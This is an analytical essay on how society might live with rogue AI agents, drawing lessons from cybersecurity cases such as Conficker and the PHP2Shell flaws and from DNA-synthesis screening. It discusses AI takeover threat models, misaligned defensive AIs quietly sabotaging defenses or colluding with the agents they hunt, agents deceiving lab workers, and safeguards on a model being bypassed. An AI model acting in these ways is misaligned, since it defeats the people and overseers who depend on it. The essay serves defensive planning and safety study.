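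Finding rogue agents faster helps, but the risk of catastrophe falls only about as much as their number does. Cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 lowers a 9.5% risk to about 1%. Making each agent a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe lowers the risk to 0.1%, even if all 1,000 remain.

Nobody knows the probabilities, and this uncertainty raises the risk. If there is a 90% chance that each agent's yearly probability is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk from 1,000 agents is about 1%, nearly all of it from the pessimistic case. Differences between agents have a similar effect. If 999 agents have a 1 in a million chance and the last one has a 1 in 20 chance, the yearly risk is about 5%, almost all of it from that one agent.

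The agents may not be independent either. In the extreme case, 1,000 copies of a model succeed or fail together. The yearly chance of a catastrophe then falls from 9.5% to 0.01%, but if one happens, all 1,000 agents succeed at once. Acting together may also give them a better chance than 1 in 10,000, because each can use what the others discover.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about people in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He proposes that at some level of technology, civilization becomes extremely likely to be devastated unless the world gets much better at policing or at global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

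The paper is based on a thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person could destroy civilization in that world, but among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls the people who would act destructively even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Such people have always existed, and their limited ability to do harm protects everyone else.

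Bostrom then varies the worst case while keeping the difficulty the same. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

Rogue agents with indifferent goals resemble the powerful actors in one of Bostrom's scenarios, who cause devastation because they have something to gain. They don't belong to his apocalyptic residual, because destruction isn't their goal. Such an agent needs both the means to cause a catastrophe and a reason to, so it is probably less dangerous than an equally capable agent with malicious goals. But these agents could far outnumber would-be mass murderers, and they could multiply faster.

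Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing the mix of human motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two. Policing of the kind he describes would make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone opposes, and would require constant surveillance. A vulnerability can also close without these measures if protection against the damage becomes cheap enough.

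### Good AI against bad AI

The AI researcher Yann LeCun briefly made the optimistic case in an interview with Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*. If somebody builds a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, he said, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies. LeCun takes for granted that the good AIs will be more capable than the bad ones.

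Buterin has a more detailed plan, called defensive acceleration, which would speed up protective technologies in particular while keeping development open and backing it with liability rules and regulation (Bitcoinist, January 2025). In July 2025, Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which misaligned AIs win the trust of their developer and the US government and then kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. Buterin accepted most of the story for the sake of argument but doubted the ending. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the forecast, quotes Buterin's response at length and answers it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

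Buterin's best argument is that the forecast should be consistent about what AI can do by 2030. It predicts that AI will be advanced enough by then to turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms. If the world's strongest AI can do that, Buterin writes, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by the same date. A bioweapon attack would still be extremely dangerous, but it probably wouldn't give the attacking AI a clean victory.

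Buterin also prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Armor, such as secure software and clean indoor air, works whoever the attacker is. Hunting means finding and stopping attackers, which in Bostrom's version requires surveillance of everyone. Buterin worries that a powerful AI could take over such a centralized system and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it is possible, but says that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible for everyone to wear body armor. He thinks the most important thing is that the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned. Although he is one of the most pessimistic participants in this debate, he adds that it is "maybe OK if less-powerful ones are misaligned".

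### The case against

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful good AIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios. One reason is that people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, while an out-of-control AI doesn't wait for permission.

A July 2025 report for the Existential Risk Observatory, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, describes a similar worry as the "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if the attacker can win in just one field and that win is enough for a takeover. The report recommends many overlapping defenses. Within one field, each extra layer multiplies the protection, as with the independent monitors described earlier. But the defender has to hold every field, so each additional field lowers the overall chance of success. If society has a 95%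 chance of holding in each of five fields, there is a 23% chance that it loses in at least one.

The theorem is true almost by definition, so its importance depends on whether any field is decisive by itself. The report's most plausible candidate is an incredibly deadly bioweapon. It rates biology as strongly favoring offense and cyberattacks as moderately favoring it, though it calls these ratings speculative. The report is also about AIs capable of taking over the world, and most rogue agents would fall well short of that. An agent that still needs people to run its power stations has little reason to kill them all, though it could threaten to kill many. For agents of modest capability, I would treat the theorem mainly as a reason to spend most of the money on the weakest field instead of spreading it evenly.

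### How far behind can the defenders be?

Kokotajlo thinks trusted AIs six months behind the best misaligned one would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several US companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that a six-month lag seems fine, because both carrying out a takeover and building physical defenses against it would take years.

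Each may be right about a different kind of contest. A cyberattack can be over in hours, so a defender with weaker models could lose before understanding the attack. Air filters take years to install with either generation of AI, and once they are installed, it hardly matters which model designed them.

Developers can also give defenders a head start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* proposes delaying broad access to capabilities that favor attackers while strengthening the use of AI in defense. In the model with 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 10 can use 9 of them if the defender has also found 10, but only 5 if the defender has found 50. But a tool for finding flaws also helps any attacker who obtains it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that building AI for defense may also speed up offense.

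### Will there be a warning?

Defenders need time, so it matters whether weak rogue agents reveal themselves before strong ones appear. A perfectly patient agent would wait until it was sure to win. The *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* report gives several reasons why real ones might not. An agent may expect its developer to replace it within months, and so prefer a small chance of success to none. It may be overconfident, or it may want something much smaller than a takeover and not care about staying hidden.

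These are good reasons to expect warnings, and the break-in at Hugging Face was arguably one. But agents that act early are the impatient and overconfident ones, so catching them provides little evidence about the others.

People also have to act on a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, asked in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. The psychosis example is a bit unfair, since nobody stood to make much money from that defense, while banks have every reason to pay for theirs. But it does show that society can't count on a defense being built just because it is technically possible, so defenses that nobody can sell need public money well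 before an attack.

### Who may act?

A company's defensive AI has to obey the law because the company does. The Observatory report lists five forms such an AI could take: a private security company, the police, the army, a security service or a sovereign power of its own. The form determines what the AI may do. With an owner's permission, it can remove a rogue agent from that owner's computers. Without permission, perhaps only a police AI could act, and only if the rogue agent was breaking the law and the country's rules allowed it. Nobody could lawfully stop an AI that gained power entirely by legal means.

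Defenders could lose through delay alone. If rogue agents add 5% to their number each day, as in the earlier example, their number keeps growing unless defenders remove them, on average, within 20 days of their appearance. A court order that takes a month would be too slow, even if monitoring found every agent on its first day.

Obeying the law also has advantages. A lawful defender can raise money openly, hire people, ask internet companies for help and expect the public to believe it. Most of what a rogue agent would do to spread, such as breaking into computers and stealing money, is already a crime, so the police usually have grounds to act, though they may be too slow. Governments can reduce the delay by deciding in advance who may disconnect which machines in an emergency, and for how long. The Observatory report warns that looser rules for defensive AI could be dangerous or make people's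 lives worse, which is a good reason to make them narrow and temporary.

Armor needs much less legal authority than hunting does. The owner of a building or a program can usually strengthen it without asking a court, and doesn't have to work out which agents are rogue. But armor costs money and takes time to put in place.

### When the defending AI is misaligned

Buterin suggests giving people AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. Kokotajlo objects that in the ending where humanity loses, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. The alignment researcher Abram Demski extends the point to defensive technology in general. In the forecast, the best AIs all belong to one coalition and would design the defenses. They could fail to produce any defense that stood in the way of a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Demski doubts that more companies would fix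 this, since even hundreds would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

Davidson suggested that the company could catch such sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work in practice. An AI could run plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and its overseers would struggle to agree on whether this was sabotage or an ordinary difference of opinion. He gave the example of OpenAI, which the public doesn't regard as evil for neglecting reforms that outside experts might rank highest. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's whole staff has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI.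 Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff were united and suspicious, but in his scenario the leadership trusts the AI.

The staff's suspicion is therefore an important safeguard that is easy to lose. In a discussion of warning shots, AI researcher David Krueger noted that OpenAI seemed to be relying heavily on AI in its investigations so far, which could cast doubt on the findings.

A misaligned defender might also cooperate with the agents it is supposed to catch. Finnveden expects that if there were several superintelligences, all misaligned, they would join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter thought that one of them might get a better deal by siding with humans against the rest. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could not check or enforce such a deal, because any tool the AI gave them to do so might have hidden flaws. The danger is smaller when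 people can still understand the agents and shut them down.

A defensive AI that nobody fully trusts can still be worth having if the original risk is large enough. In the illustration above, 1,000 rogue agents created a yearly risk of 9.5%. Suppose a defensive AI makes each of them a hundred times less likely to succeed, but has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe itself because it has so much access. The total risk falls to about 1.1%. The defender would do more harm than good only if its own risk were above roughly 9.4%. With just ten rogue agents, however, the yearly risk without the defender was only 0.1%, and the same defender would make it about ten times higher.

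A society with few rogue agents should therefore be reluctant to give any AI broad powers to hunt them. It can still use AI to write patches and design air filters. People and other models can test these before relying on them, and they keep working after the AI is switched off.

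## What cybersecurity shows about living with attackers

The internet has kept working for decades even though attackers always control some of the machines on it, including their own servers and ordinary computers they have taken over. Banks and hospitals can still use it because most attacks fail and they can usually repair the damage from the rest.

Security engineers have long settled for living with attackers. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox maker Mozilla, says the industry had so far fought security "to a draw". Companies like Mozilla quietly accepted that they couldn't get rid of every flaw and tried to make attacks so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. A society that planned to live with rogue agents would have a similar aim, but AI is now changing what attacks cost.

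### How the defense works

Many break-ins depend on a flaw in a program. Defenders look for flaws and release updates called patches, which close the flaws on any machine that installs them.

Other measures assume that some attacks will succeed. Companies limit each account's privileges, so an intruder who takes over a receptionist's account can't change the payroll. They keep backups so they can restore what an intruder deletes. Police and security firms also carry out takedowns, in which they seize the servers or web addresses used to control hijacked machines.

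In the earlier model of arrivals, growth and removal, patching lowers growth because it leaves intruders fewer machines to break into. Cleaning infected machines raises the removal rate. Limited privileges and backups reduce the harm each intruder does. A takedown also reduces harm because nobody can control the hijacked machines afterward, even though they remain infected.

### Conficker

Conficker is the best-measured example of what happens after a takedown. It is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had only just patched. By January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the patch. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) traced the infection over almost six years.

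Each machine infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact 250 new web addresses a day, from a list that the worm calculated. The attackers had to register only one of those addresses to send new instructions, while defenders had to block them all. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, address registries and academics formed a working group to block the addresses. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes nearly a year of containment work.

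The group mostly succeeded, but it made small errors twice in March, and the attackers used them to update part of their network. The new version drew on 50,000 new addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April the attackers began using it to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought.

The defenders pointed the blocked addresses at their own servers, so most infected machines contacted those servers about once a day. The logs for 2009 contain 223 million IP addresses, far more than there were infected machines, because many home connections change address often. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses in each hour and compared the trends in 62 countries.

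Infections peaked around the end of 2010, at about 0.1% of broadband subscribers in the median country and more than 1% in the worst. They then fell by a fairly constant percentage each year, with a median of 37%. At that rate, infections halve about every eighteen months and fall by 99% in about ten years. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after defenders had cut it off from the people who wrote it.

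Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands ran national cleanup campaigns that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers remove the worm, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. This is weak evidence against cleanup campaigns in general, because few countries had one and the providers may have ignored a worm that no longer threatened anybody. But two North American providers that contacted their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others soon caught the worm again.

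A country's software piracy rate and general level of information technology mattered far more. Together they explained 78% of the variation in peak infections among users of vulnerable Windows versions. Other things equal, countries with high piracy rates had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software. Asghari and colleagues therefore favor installing security updates by default on every machine, including those with pirated software.

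The cleanup was much too slow to explain why the leftover infection was bearable. Infections fell by 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day. If ten new rogue agents appeared each day, as in the earlier example, and removal outpaced growth by only 0.13% a day, their number would eventually reach about 7,800 instead of 100. Conficker was bearable because the infected machines had lost contact with anyone who could use them. In 2014 it was still among the world's largest networks of hijacked machines, but it had almost no capability.

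Even so, Conficker was not completely harmless. Asghari and colleagues found it at 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat. Comparing the addresses day by day reduced the overlap to 6%, which is still a lot for two rare infections. Owners who had left one infection untreated for years were apparently easy targets for the next.

### AI finds flaws for both sides

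In February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox. According to Anthropic, that was more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla then got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to better methods of steering them and filtering their output.

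How much safer this makes Firefox depends on how many flaws are left. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and nobody knows what share of Firefox's flaws the 423 represent. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* wondered "how deep the pit is", and how long a project would have to work only on security before the models stopped finding so many flaws. Mozilla thinks defenders can now win decisively. It may be right about Firefox, but Firefox is a favorable case because one organization maintains the code and sends updates to hundreds of millions of users.

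Attackers can also learn from the fixes. A patch shows roughly where the flaw was, and turning that hint into a working attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them without help. It also built 8 attacks from 21 Windows patches that gave a low-privilege account full control of the machine. So limiting an agent's privileges works only as long as the software that enforces the limits is up to date.

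An attacker no longer needs a restricted model to turn public security fixes into working attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

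These experiments are the best evidence of how AI has changed the race between patching and attack. When Conficker appeared, people who installed updates promptly were safe from the flaw it first used. In the Firefox experiments, even people who updated promptly would have been exposed, because there was no update to install. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, mainly to protect people who update slowly. This protects them much less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

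Finding flaws faster can hurt companies that are slow to install updates. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install each update, and attackers can exploit every serious flaw as soon as the fix is public. With one update a year, the company is exposed about 8% of the time. With one a month, it is exposed almost constantly, even though the software is getting better. Installing updates faster is the main remedy, and it becomes more valuable as AI finds more flaws.

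### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 these problems occurred together in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had found several flaws in it in 2024, which went unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. PHP's small team of maintainers had known about one of the flaws for two years, according to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

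In early August 2026, Calif, a security firm, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could seize control of a server running PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes what followed. A working group prepared the fix in secret for about ten weeks, changing around 200 files and adding more than 10,000 lines of code. On Tuesday, October 20, the flaws' official reference numbers began appearing on forums, along with a severity score of 10 out of 10, though the true score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. On Wednesday morning, another company, Chainguard, released software that already contained the fix.

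The PHP security team released emergency updates that day. Government agencies, media organizations and other website operators around the world took services offline while they prepared to install the updates. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the downtime was a precaution and does not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That seems to have been true in August, but attackers knew about the flaws before the patches came out. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on October 17, three days before the leaks and four days before the patches. Either the flaws had leaked earlier or someone else had found them independently.

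Arghire also reports "mass activity" soon after the patches came out. But by October 26, attacks had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers, and there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both accounts can be right if most attempts failed. Security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote that week that the public attack programs apparently didn't work. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, reportedly had working ones but had not released them.

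The good outcome in October was partly luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit. Sanabria expected that somebody would eventually manage it, and on November 4 Ferreira reported that a new attack combining PHP2Shell flaws was doing severe damage to servers. Still, the worst fears don't seem to have come true. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

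An emergency can be real even if some operators overreact to it. Nobody could know on October 21 how long attackers would need to build a working attack, and a day offline does most websites much less harm than losing control of their servers. Reacting the same way every month would be much more disruptive, and operators might stop responding. More emergencies like this are likely, because many projects have old bug reports that were dismissed as harmless. Projects could use AI to recheck those reports before attackers do.

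That work needs funding. The PHP Foundation (2026), which pays developers from donations and grants, announced a new security team in May after winning a grant meant to protect open-source software. Much of the web was relying on this small organization to make a very large fix correctly.

### What six months can buy

Defenders who get the strongest models first have a head start over attackers who must rely on open-weight ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates this lead. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

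Other estimates are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two slightly older open models with closed ones and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks.

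A model's developer can give defenders a little more time. Z.ai said it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and would first give access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The safeguards don't seem to have been very effective. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiments by Ament and colleagues also suggest that GLM-5.3 is useful to attackers.

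Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview have already used their lead to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Somebody then has to write a fix for each one, and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. The PHP fix took ten weeks to write, more than a third of a lead of six and a half months. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that the best AI models can find and fix flaws in the time left, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part.

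Some machines are harder to patch than others. A browser can update itself, and a well-run website can install an emergency patch within a day or two. But Arghire notes that many web servers run outdated versions of PHP, and Sanabria adds that PHP is also inside old home routers, storage boxes and office appliances. The makers of these devices may no longer supply patches, and many owners would not know they needed one.

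The Conficker worm gives a rough idea of how slowly the last machines get fixed. At the median rate of decline, only about 22% of infections would disappear in six and a half months. Removing a worm differs from installing a patch, and the owners of infected machines were probably less careful than most. The comparison is still relevant because attackers can choose the machines whose owners are least careful.

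Owners can still protect some machines they can't patch. Sanabria considers the old devices a low risk as long as nobody can reach them from an untrusted network, so disconnecting them from the internet would help a great deal, though less against a rogue agent that already works inside the company. Large network providers can also block known attacks before they reach an unpatched machine, a proposal discussed under the Schneier on Security post.

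Defenders with this month's best model can find flaws that attackers with open-weight models may not find for another six months, and this lead continues because both sides keep getting better models. If owners install the fixes within those six months, the flaws are gone before attackers find them. If installation takes a year, many machines will always have about six months' worth of flaws that attackers can find. Getting updates installed in three months instead of a year would therefore do more good than delaying open-weight models by a few more weeks.

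Defenders have this lead only over attackers who depend on open-weight models. A rogue agent running on a company's newest model already has the most advanced capabilities, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own. Against such an agent, defenders need access to a model at least as strong, and they may have no lead. Governments also can't count on keeping attack skills from malicious users. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action on AI. Uren (2026) reads it as an admission that limiting these skills to well-meaning users is no longer possible.

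### Why a rogue agent is worse than a worm

Conficker stopped improving once defenders cut it off from its authors. They had enabled it to spread through USB sticks in December 2008, greatly expanded the list of addresses it contacted in March and found a way to make money from it in April. The infected machines that lost contact with them kept trying the same kinds of addresses for years. A rogue agent can make its own plans, so cutting it off from other agents would not leave it idle. It could notice a takedown, work out how it was detected and try something else.

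GameoverZeus is a better guide than Conficker to how a takedown of rogue agents might go. Its operators were still active when defenders tried to take control of it, and Asghari and colleagues describe the result as "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. Defenders can win such a contest for months and still have to keep committing resources to it. They would also lack the most reassuring feature of the Conficker case, where the many machines that stayed infected did almost nothing.

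An agent that can make money could be harder to contain than a worm. Conficker stopped growing around the end of 2010, apparently because it had run out of vulnerable machines, so patching limited how many it could infect. The fake antivirus business was part of a $72 million fraud, but people ran it and took the proceeds. An agent that could run such a fraud itself could use the money to rent more computers, which patching would not prevent.

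Unlike an agent, a worm can run on almost any computer. The forgotten home PCs that kept Conficker going could not run a frontier model. A rogue agent could use them to hide its traffic or steal passwords, but it would need much better hardware to run on. This hardware limit is weakening. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the model size needed to reach a fixed, fairly modest score on general tests had fallen about tenfold in a year, and that models small enough for consumer hardware could already support several kinds of fraud and disinformation. Puri warns that test scores can exaggerate how useful a model is, and breaking into well-defended systems is harder than writing scam emails. For now, agents that could run on neglected home computers are much weaker than those that need a data center.

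## What biosecurity shows about early detection and slow defense

Mozilla can send a finished Firefox fix to hundreds of millions of computers at almost no extra cost. But somebody has to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine, while the virus copies itself inside the people it infects. Masks and air filters are no easier to deliver. A single successful attack could also kill more people in biology than in any other field, so biology is probably the hardest field in which to tolerate even a few capable attackers.

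### What a few weeks of delay cost

Suppose a disease outbreak starts with one case and the number of cases doubles every three days. After t days, there will be 2^(t/3) cases. If doctors notice the outbreak after 21 days, there will be 128 cases. If they notice after 42 days, there will be about 16,000. A city health department could probably trace and isolate 128 people. It would have little hope of doing so with 16,000, and if it took three days to organize a response, there would be about 32,000 cases by the time it started.

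We can use the same arithmetic to value better monitoring. A test that detects an outbreak at a tenth of the size gives warning about ten days earlier, because tenfold growth takes just over three doublings of three days each. Sampling daily instead of weekly can give warning up to six days earlier, which is enough time for cases to quadruple.

Anyone monitoring rogue agents that copy themselves would have the same problem, but the deadline depends on how fast the agents multiply. At the 5% a day of the earlier model, their number doubles in about two weeks, so each agent would become about eight if nobody noticed for 42 days. If the number doubled every day, one agent would become two million in three weeks. A monthly audit, which might be good enough at 5% a day, would then be useless. Planners therefore need to estimate the shortest plausible doubling time before they can say how quick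 their monitoring has to be.

### Delay, Detect, Defend

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that within a decade tens of thousands of people might be able to start a pandemic on their own. He proposed that governments first delay the threat by keeping dangerous knowledge and materials out of reach. Meanwhile, they would build a system to detect new outbreaks early and defend people with equipment and buildings that prevent infection.

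Delay is meant to buy time for detection and defense. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus able to cause a new pandemic. To keep it that way, Esvelt wants a treaty against the experiments that would identify one, and liability insurance for research that could end in catastrophe. Esvelt acknowledges that both proposals conflict with a strong norm of openness in science. Efforts to screen synthetic DNA orders have made more progress.

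Esvelt isn't neutral about this plan, because he co-founded SecureDNA, which works on screening, and SecureBio, which works on detection. The plan is still a convenient standard for assessing what governments have and haven't done.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually send the sequence to a company and get the DNA in the mail. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check that the customer is legitimate. Esvelt estimated that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.

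*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of more than 700 known providers. The share of orders screened is surely much higher, because the biggest companies mostly screen and some small ones may screen without announcing it. But an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also costs money and slows orders, so companies that skip it can undercut those that don't.

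*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a stricter policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested, and the software will report flagged orders directly to the authorities. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

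It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, which is a large gap. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens gets no federal funding. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to more of the market, and they have unusual backing. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter for mandatory screening, signed by American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

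Other countries are also moving slowly. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the European Union to adopt a law in 2027 with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's bill has stalled. Mehta and Hopkins put more hope in the American market because the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Under a US law, foreign suppliers would have to screen if they wanted American customers. That might make about half of the world's orders safer, but the other half would still be a problem.

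*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the funder Sentinel Bio would count as victory by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Since that could leave up to a fifth of suppliers without screening, Sentinel Bio also wants enough secrecy that a would-be attacker can't tell which ones don't screen. Secrecy works better against a person guessing than against an agent that can patiently research hundreds of companies, so it is a weak substitute for getting the remaining suppliers to screen.

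### AI-designed proteins

Screening software has traditionally looked for sequences that resemble known threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI could get around this. They used open-source design software to produce altered versions of harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use.

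Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports on roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins. The tools flagged nearly all of the proteins in their original form but missed many of the altered versions. After the researchers and the makers of the tools wrote and installed updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still work.

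The work took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have done any harm. The original weakness may therefore have been somewhat less serious than it looks, and the 97% figure depends on a computer's prediction of which designs matter.

The repair went well compared with the PHP emergency. Defenders found the weakness first, and a few software updates improved screening at every company that installed them. The hundreds of suppliers with no visible screening are a much bigger problem than a 3% miss rate, and software updates can't help them. For now, getting those suppliers to screen would probably do more good than improving the best tools.

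### An agent still needs a laboratory

Software has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. A program for breaking into computers can be used as soon as an agent writes it, whereas a genetic sequence is harmless until someone physically makes it. Mehta and Hopkins call this step the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. Puri notes that even if a language model could design a virus, its user would still need access to a laboratory.

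A rogue agent therefore needs a supplier that will ship to it, a laboratory to receive the package and, for now, usually a person to do the work. Any of these might get suspicious and call the police. The agent could lie about the work's purpose, but it would have to keep up the lie for weeks with someone who can see what is on the bench. Defenders get far fewer chances like these to catch an attacker who breaks into computers.

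Cloud laboratories weaken this protection. They use robots to run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, so the customer needs no laboratory skills or human helper. Mehta and Hopkins mention automated laboratories and AI agents among the trends that make screening more urgent, but they don't estimate how much difference either makes.

The loss may be smaller than it sounds. A cloud laboratory is a company with customer records and a reputation to protect, and it can check experiments before running them. A technician whom an agent has hired and deceived has less information and probably less reason to ask questions. Most cloud laboratories would also have to get their DNA from a supplier, whose checks would still apply. The main danger would be a laboratory that checked nothing and made its own DNA.

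Benchtop machines that make DNA already exist, and they let laboratories make it without ordering from a supplier. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under set conditions. This is a good solution where it applies, because it keeps the checkpoint by moving it into the machine. It won't apply to machines sold in places without such a rule.

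Customer checks are weakest against an agent that works for a respectable laboratory and orders supplies in its name, because the laboratory is a legitimate customer. Checking the sequence still works, because the danger of a sequence doesn't depend on who orders it. Laboratories that let agents place orders could also have a person approve any order the software flags.

Automation is a reason to hurry because robots are removing the need for a human helper faster than they are removing the need for DNA. Defense therefore has to rely more on the supplier's check.

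### Looking for outbreaks in sewage

If prevention fails, someone has to detect the pathogen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes methods ranging from PCR tests to metagenomic sequencing. PCR tests are simple but find only the particular pathogens they target. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a pathogen that nobody has seen before. It has been slower and more expensive than PCR, although its cost has fallen.

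Esvelt favors sequencing everything because defenders then don't have to guess what to look for. A computer can flag any sequence whose share of the samples keeps growing exponentially, as every pandemic does at first. This method matters most for diseases that cause no alarming symptoms early on. HIV has killed about 36 million people, and an equally subtle virus that spread faster could reach much of the world before doctors knew it existed.

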